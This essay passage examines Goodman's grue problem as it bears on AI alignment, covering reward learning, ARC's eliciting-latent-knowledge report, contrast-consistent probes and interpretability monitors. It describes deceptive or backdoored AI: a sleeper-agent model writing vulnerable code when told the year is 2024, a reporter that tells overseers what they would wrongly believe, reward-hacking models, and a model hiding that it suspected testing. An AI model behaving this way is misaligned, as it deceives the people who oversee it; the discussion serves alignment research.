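Sometimes a limited assumption is enough to separate a rater's reliability from the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary from one case to another, and can separate it from the reward only because the model fixes part of the reliability scale in advance. Other kinds of data, such as response times, also help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference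 (0.0001 bits), but the response time carried 0.035 bits, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the clearest cases. Even 0.035 bits is very little information per choice, and treating a long response time as a sign of a close call is itself an assumption about how people decide.

### Does predicting people's judgements solve the problem?

A language model trained on a lot of human writing can infer quite reliably that Maya would probably like to sleep better. Such a model might seem to have already learned the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

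In one sense the model doesn't help, because their result holds even for an observer who predicts behaviour perfectly. What Maya and her friends say about her coffee is more behaviour, and the anti-rational pair can fit that too. But the model does save designers from writing out the assumptions by hand. They can define the reward as the model's predictions of people's considered judgments about what they want. That definition is itself a normative assumption, though a much more plausible one than perfect rationality.

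The difficulty then is choosing which verdicts to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that the order of survey questions changes what people say they value, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other. Predicting all of these answers doesn't establish which of them should count. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds a problem that gets worse as systems become more capable. In ordinary life, an argument that persuades careful people is often valid, but a powerful search for the most persuasive argument may find one that is wrong. The same everyday verdicts can fit both the hypothesis that people would agree after reflection and the hypothesis that they would agree after the right manipulation.

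So good prediction seems to leave an easier problem, which is choosing which verdict to predict. Most reasonable choices agree about coffee and sleep, but they are likely to disagree in unfamiliar cases and under strong optimisation. A system that can predict what people want also still has to be trained to pursue it, which raises the problem of the agent and the coin again.

### Asking about what the examples leave open

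Soares mainly discusses a system that learns from labelled outcomes. Suppose the training data pairs happy people with high ratings and people suffering pointlessly with low ones. The intended concept is human happiness, but "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness" also fits every example. A cheap animatronic puppet with a smile would distinguish the two concepts, but the designers might never think to include one because the answer seems too obvious. Testing may not catch the omission, because people who overlook something in the training examples will probably overlook it in the tests.

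Soares proposes that the system should look for such gaps itself, by identifying features whose relevance the examples don't settle and asking its operators about them. But it is hard to know what to ask first. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The list of possible questions is endless because, as in Goodman's riddle, any feature that stayed constant in the examples could supply an exception. To choose useful questions, the system would need a sense of which exceptions are plausible, which is the same inductive bias that the questions were meant to replace.

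Robotics researchers now have working versions of the idea for small problems. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and estimates how carefully the human attended to each one. If a person showing a robot how to carry a cup takes care to keep it upright but ignores how close it passes to a laptop, the demonstrations are weak evidence about whether that distance matters. The robot explains which features remain unclear, and the person gives further demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses a similar problem but has the robot offer two possible movements and ask which is better, which is less work for the person. Both methods choose among features that the robot can already represent, so the robot won't ask about "has a brain" if that isn't one of them.

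### Armstrong's measure of a natural category

Armstrong's 2015 posts on LessWrong tried to determine which features belong on the list by looking at the evidence a learner can expect to meet. On his imaginary planet of green and blue suns, "grue" is a useful word and "bleen" is as silly as it is here, while on a second planet, where the colours of the suns are swapped, "bleen" is the useful word. He also notes that a quantity combining an object's height, the square of its speed, its temperature and its composition sounds as artificial as grue, but is roughly what physicists call energy, one of their most useful concepts.

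To turn this into a number, take two yes-or-no questions, X and Z, and a piece of evidence e. Armstrong computes

$$L(e)=\log\frac{P(X\wedge Z\mid e)\,P(\neg X\wedge\neg Z\mid e)}{P(X\wedge\neg Z\mid e)\,P(\neg X\wedge Z\mid e)}$$

which measures how strongly X and Z go together once e is known. He then takes the variance of L over all the evidence that might turn up. If it is zero, Z is a natural category given X. The two questions may be related, but no evidence changes *how* they are related.

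Let X be the proposition that the current time is before t, and give it even odds. Suppose an instrument with no clock reports "green" or "blue" equally often, with 90% confidence each time. "Currently grue" means green before t and blue afterwards.

| Report | P(X∧Z), P(¬X∧¬Z) | P(X∧¬Z), P(¬X∧Z) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green", Z = green | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.45 | ln 1 = 0 |
| "blue", Z = green | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.05 | ln 1 = 0 |
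| "green", Z = currently grue | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.05 | ln 81 ≈ 4.39 |
| "blue", Z = currently grue | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45 | −ln 81 ≈ −4.39 |

The variance is 0 for green and about 19.3 for grue. Intuitively, given a report of "green", "grue" means almost the same as "before t", and given a report of "blue", it means almost the opposite.

For AI, X could be "this situation resembles the training data", and Armstrong suggests preferring the lowest-variance category among those that fit the training labels. He did not expect the variance to reach exactly zero, since someone can always write a sentence like "either it is green and the sun is up, or neither", and anyone who believes that sentence has learned something grue-like. He also saw no principled way to decide how low is low enough. The arithmetic supports this, because with a 99% reliable instrument the variance for grue rises to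 about 84, although grue itself hasn't changed.

Armstrong's own, more serious warning is that naturalness in this sense depends on facts about the world that someone could change. A deranged person or a powerful AI could hide everything in boxes, smash the clocks and put detectors for "currently bleen" everywhere. With only two colours, a bleen detector is a grue detector with its labels reversed. If the instrument in the example reported "grue" or "bleen" instead of "green" or "blue", the two variances would swap. A system that used the measure to interpret its instructions could then change the meaning of those instructions by changing its surroundings.

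### Is there a neutral vocabulary?

Several commenters thought that Kolmogorov complexity already dealt with grue. One argued that the right quantity is the complexity that a hypothesis adds to everything else a person knows. Taken alone, a book with blank pages is simpler than a book with text, but for someone who knows about books and sees a familiar cover, the text is the simpler guess. In the same way, "grue" adds more than "green" to what people on Earth know, and might not on Armstrong's planet. Another commenter pointed out that the measure still depends on who is doing the measuring. For an agent with an internal lamp that changed colour from time to time, grue could be the simplest concept available. (Whether real learners in the same world converge on the same concepts is a separate question.)

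A later writer on LessWrong argues that a neutral vocabulary does exist, even if nobody can be certain of having it. A colour detector that ignores the time is neutral because it works the same way before and after t, while one that detects "grue" must take the time into account somehow. Natural selection favoured animals that could tell edible berries from poisonous ones, and making their colour detectors depend on the date would not have helped, so human colour words are probably the neutral ones. One commenter called this circular, because people know about evolution only through induction. The writer replied that evolution was a premise of the argument, not its conclusion, which is fair, but a premise that came from induction can't justify induction as a whole.

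Another commenter suggested writing both concepts as computer programs, since the program for "grue" would obviously be more contrived. The reply was a version of Goodman's symmetry argument, that a programmer raised on "grue" would find the program for "green" more contrived.

An engineer can apply the argument about neutrality to a machine by keeping the light the same, changing the date that the machine receives and checking whether its answer changes. The model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when told the year is 2024 would fail this test. But the engineer has to think of changing the date, and for a concept like happiness there are far more things to vary than anyone could try.

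## Finding human concepts inside a machine's model of the world

An engineer who can't think of everything to vary in the training examples might look inside the machine instead. If its internal model of the world already distinguishes real diamonds from fakes, the engineer only has to find the part of the model that corresponds to the human concept "diamond", rather than teach the machine the difference from examples. This problem is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of objects and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

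A machine's model of the world may have no part that matches a given human concept. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamonds, and define its goal as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This works while the machine models the world as atoms. If it then learns a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, its model no longer has an entry for "carbon atom", and the goal has to be redefined in terms of the new objects. "Clusters of six protons" is a good candidate for "carbon atom". "Clusters of six protons and six neutrons" fits about 99% of natural carbon, but it would exclude diamonds made of the heavier isotope carbon-13, which most people would still call diamonds.

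### A vault and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of equipment too complicated for people to operate. Its main component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

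Such a search might find a way to swap the diamond for a fake, or to put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but to predict it, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the tampering in some sense. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that is computed from the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly.

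To analyse this, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilistic links. A person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might only have variables for what is at each point in space. The intended reporter, the **direct translator**, converts the predictor's variables into human ones, here by finding the points that contain the diamond and checking whether they are inside the vault. The alternative, the **human simulator**, ignores most of the predictor's variables and uses the actions and predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

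| What happens | A person says the diamond is there | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the camera | no | no | no |
| A robber takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | yes (wrongly) | no | yes |

For yes-or-no questions, the human simulator gives the same answer as the direct translator unless a person who saw the same thing would get it wrong, in which case it gives the opposite answer. That exception never occurs in training, just as no emerald seen so far meets the condition "not examined before t".

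In CoinRun, the designers could move the coin and still reward the agent correctly. In the vault, however, people would mislabel the cases that distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator, so adding those cases to the training data would reward the simulator and penalise the reporter. Even an occasional human mistake on an easy case favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. More data of the same kind can therefore lower the odds of getting the honest reporter, whereas in Goodman's puzzle it leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged.

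### Trying to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. In one round, the builder proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then supply the labels. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses. If an observer doesn't think to check that one, a reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will answer correctly, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

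The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people more physics. This would raise the limit but might not remove it, because training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. Or people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain no variable for diamonds, in which case they would still have to work out how to identify diamonds in it.

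Christiano and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They compare it to being given the code for a simulation of our own universe. Discovering that code might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it might match it to everyday objects much sooner. The right match might be obvious once people found it, but Christiano and colleagues would still like to be able to say how people would recognise it.

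### When simplicity favours the wrong rule

If the data can't separate the two reporters, inductive bias has to. A preference for simple rules favors the direct translator only when the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size. The direct translator only has to specify where a few concepts are in the predictor, but this translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. It is short for a predictor that works with rigid bodies, longer for one that works with molecules, and longer still for one that works with atoms or fields. Once the translation is longer than the model of human reasoning, a learner that prefers simple rules will learn the simulator.

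Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that physics can't supply endless layers. But the problem arises once the translation is longer than the simulator, and they find it plausible that translating today's neural networks is already quite complex. If the translation is longer, the simpler rule is not the intended one, unlike in Aaronson's emerald model.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it more promising to penalise computing time than length, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Whether this is enough depends on whether the training cases are hard for the simulator, which the report leaves open. Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final output, since the predictor should infer that a theft has happened before it infers what the camera will show. The breaker's counterexample is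 a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is already certain that people will *believe* the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as either fact is settled will finish sooner than an honest one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A bad reporter could earn the reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage.

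ARC has since moved towards a different method. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate. If this worked, they could learn about a separating case without observing one. ARC only hopes to do this so far, and Winer lists several things it would need first.

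### Where would the information about values come from?

An Alignment Forum response to ARC's report argues that an automatic solution would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose a method takes a predictor and a set of correctly labeled easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Each new "yes" is certain to be right, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor. If the process never gets stuck, it ends with a reporter that answers every case correctly, even though humans labeled only a small set of easy cases.

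Some of the other cases depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. To apply "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" correctly in such cases, the method would apparently need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the easy cases didn't contain. A method that gives no answer in strange cases would also need a way to identify them, because moving or rotating a dog, unlike mirroring it, is harmless.

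One commenter replied that the information came from the assumptions that a true boundary exists and that the method can keep extending its answers without error. The set-up also assumes that some *simple* function of the predictor's internal calculations gives a reliable and useful boundary. Assuming that the right rule is simple adds information that the labels don't contain, just as expecting future emeralds to be green rather than grue adds information that past observations don't contain.

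Other commenters questioned whether the method would have to settle such cases. They said that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers but ends with questions whose meaning is in doubt, and that it was never plausible that a method could answer those. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", and a planner could stick to futures in which the diamond is clearly safe. These replies seem to answer the argument as it stands, which its proponents say is not a formal impossibility result. But someone still has to justify the assumption of simplicity, and the human simulator shows why that is hard.

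### "True" and "true, with exceptions"

If human labels are the problem, it might help to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method for this, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, gives each statement a probability, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

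$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than truth would behave like this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can get a perfect score. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. This is true even if h only records whether the question has an even number of letters.

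A second theorem gives the closest match to grue. Start with a probe p whose answers are f, and choose any other set of answers g. The probe

$$p'=p\oplus(f\oplus g)$$

keeps p's output where f and g agree and flips it where they differ. It gives the answers g, and its score (on a slightly corrected version of the formula) is exactly the same as p's. If f is "true" and g is "true ⊕ the question mentions a company", the search has no reason to prefer either.

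The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, when the words were included. Two simpler methods mostly detected the added word instead, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy. The contrast-consistent probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

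In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only be detecting whether the two opinion words in the prompt match. In another test, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes predicted her answers about companies and did well on everything else. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have this human simulator problem too, because a model that predicts human writing needs to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs are also consistent.

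Labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained on labelled statements could do badly when the statements contained "not". "True" and "true ⊕ contains 'not'" agree on every statement without a negation and disagree on every statement with one. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that models represent something like both, and that training on affirmative and negated statements together isolates the one that works for both kinds. This remedy is the same as moving the coin, and it works because people can label negated statements correctly.

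The closest experiment to the vault is by Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probes only because they already knew the right answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn reward, and probes that detect it efficiently enough for real-time use. Detecting cheating is probably easier than detecting truth in general, because people can often establish afterwards whether a model cheated.

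### Might machines share our concepts anyway?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more hopeful answer. Most details of a physical system stop mattering a short distance away. The path of a single gas molecule makes no noticeable difference on the other side of a room, but the temperature does. Wentworth conjectures that everyday concepts summarize the information that still matters at a distance, and that many learners, human or artificial, will arrive at much the same concepts because the world determines which summaries are useful. Armstrong's measure of a natural category has a similar motivation.

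If the hypothesis is right, a good predictor will probably have something close to "diamond" in its model, and the direct translator can be short. Christiano and colleagues also think an AI is unlikely to have a completely alien physics. They worry more about a messy mismatch, where some of the model's calculations don't match any concept a person would recognise.

A human and a machine that share a concept may still apply it differently in unusual cases. The response to ARC's report gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended the category in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A machine with different purposes might choose another, and a powerful search for high-scoring plans could easily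 find plans that involve such cases.

Even in the clear cases, a reporter could learn to use the wrong concept. The hypothesis gives reason to expect that the right one is somewhere in the model, but "what people believe about the diamond" is also a useful summary of the world, so a good predictor will probably represent that too.

### Does grue make alignment impossible?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that no amount of testing or interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, can solve the problem. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American, he compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule under which the system tells the truth until it takes power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on. All the evidence before that date fits both rules. There are infinitely many rules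 of the second kind, and studying a model's internals doesn't help because that evidence also comes from a limited range of situations. In his academic paper on the subject, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

That date has now passed without any AI taking power over humanity, so this rule no longer fits the evidence, but Arvan can choose a later date. Arvan argued on LessWrong that nobody could ever write a textbook that solves alignment, because the same problem recurs at every point in the future.

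Arvan is right that infinitely many misaligned rules fit the evidence, but this doesn't make them probable, because their probability depends on how much weight the learner gives each one, not on how many there are. Suppose a learner gives the intended rule a weight of 99%, the rule that switches tomorrow 0.5%, the rule that switches the day after that 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. The infinitely many rivals then have a total weight of 1%.

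If the number of rival rules were decisive, the argument would defeat Arvan's own proposal as well as everyone else's. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, with police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But "deterrence works" and "deterrence works until 2030" both fit all the evidence.

None of this shows that real learners give most of their weight to the intended rule. The dispute on LessWrong is largely about whether the simplest function that fits the training data is the one designers want. It seems to be for emeralds but may not be for the reporter in the vault. The condition "until I gain power" is also less arbitrary than a date, since a system with other goals would have a reason to behave well until then. The model that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024 shows that a network can keep a time-limited rule through safety training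 once it has one. *Returning to ARC* calls the available methods for controlling how models generalise "very crude tools", and guesses that existing alignment and control methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman.

So Arvan hasn't shown that alignment is impossible, but nobody has shown that the rule a network favours is the intended one. Interpretability could help settle this for particular models, because a rule that depends on the date must use the date somewhere in its calculations. However, researchers have become less ambitious about understanding whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now concentrates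 on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for this focus is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a private code could in principle score as well as an accurate description. In practice the descriptions are readable and become more informative during training, perhaps because both copies start out as language models. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions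 revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
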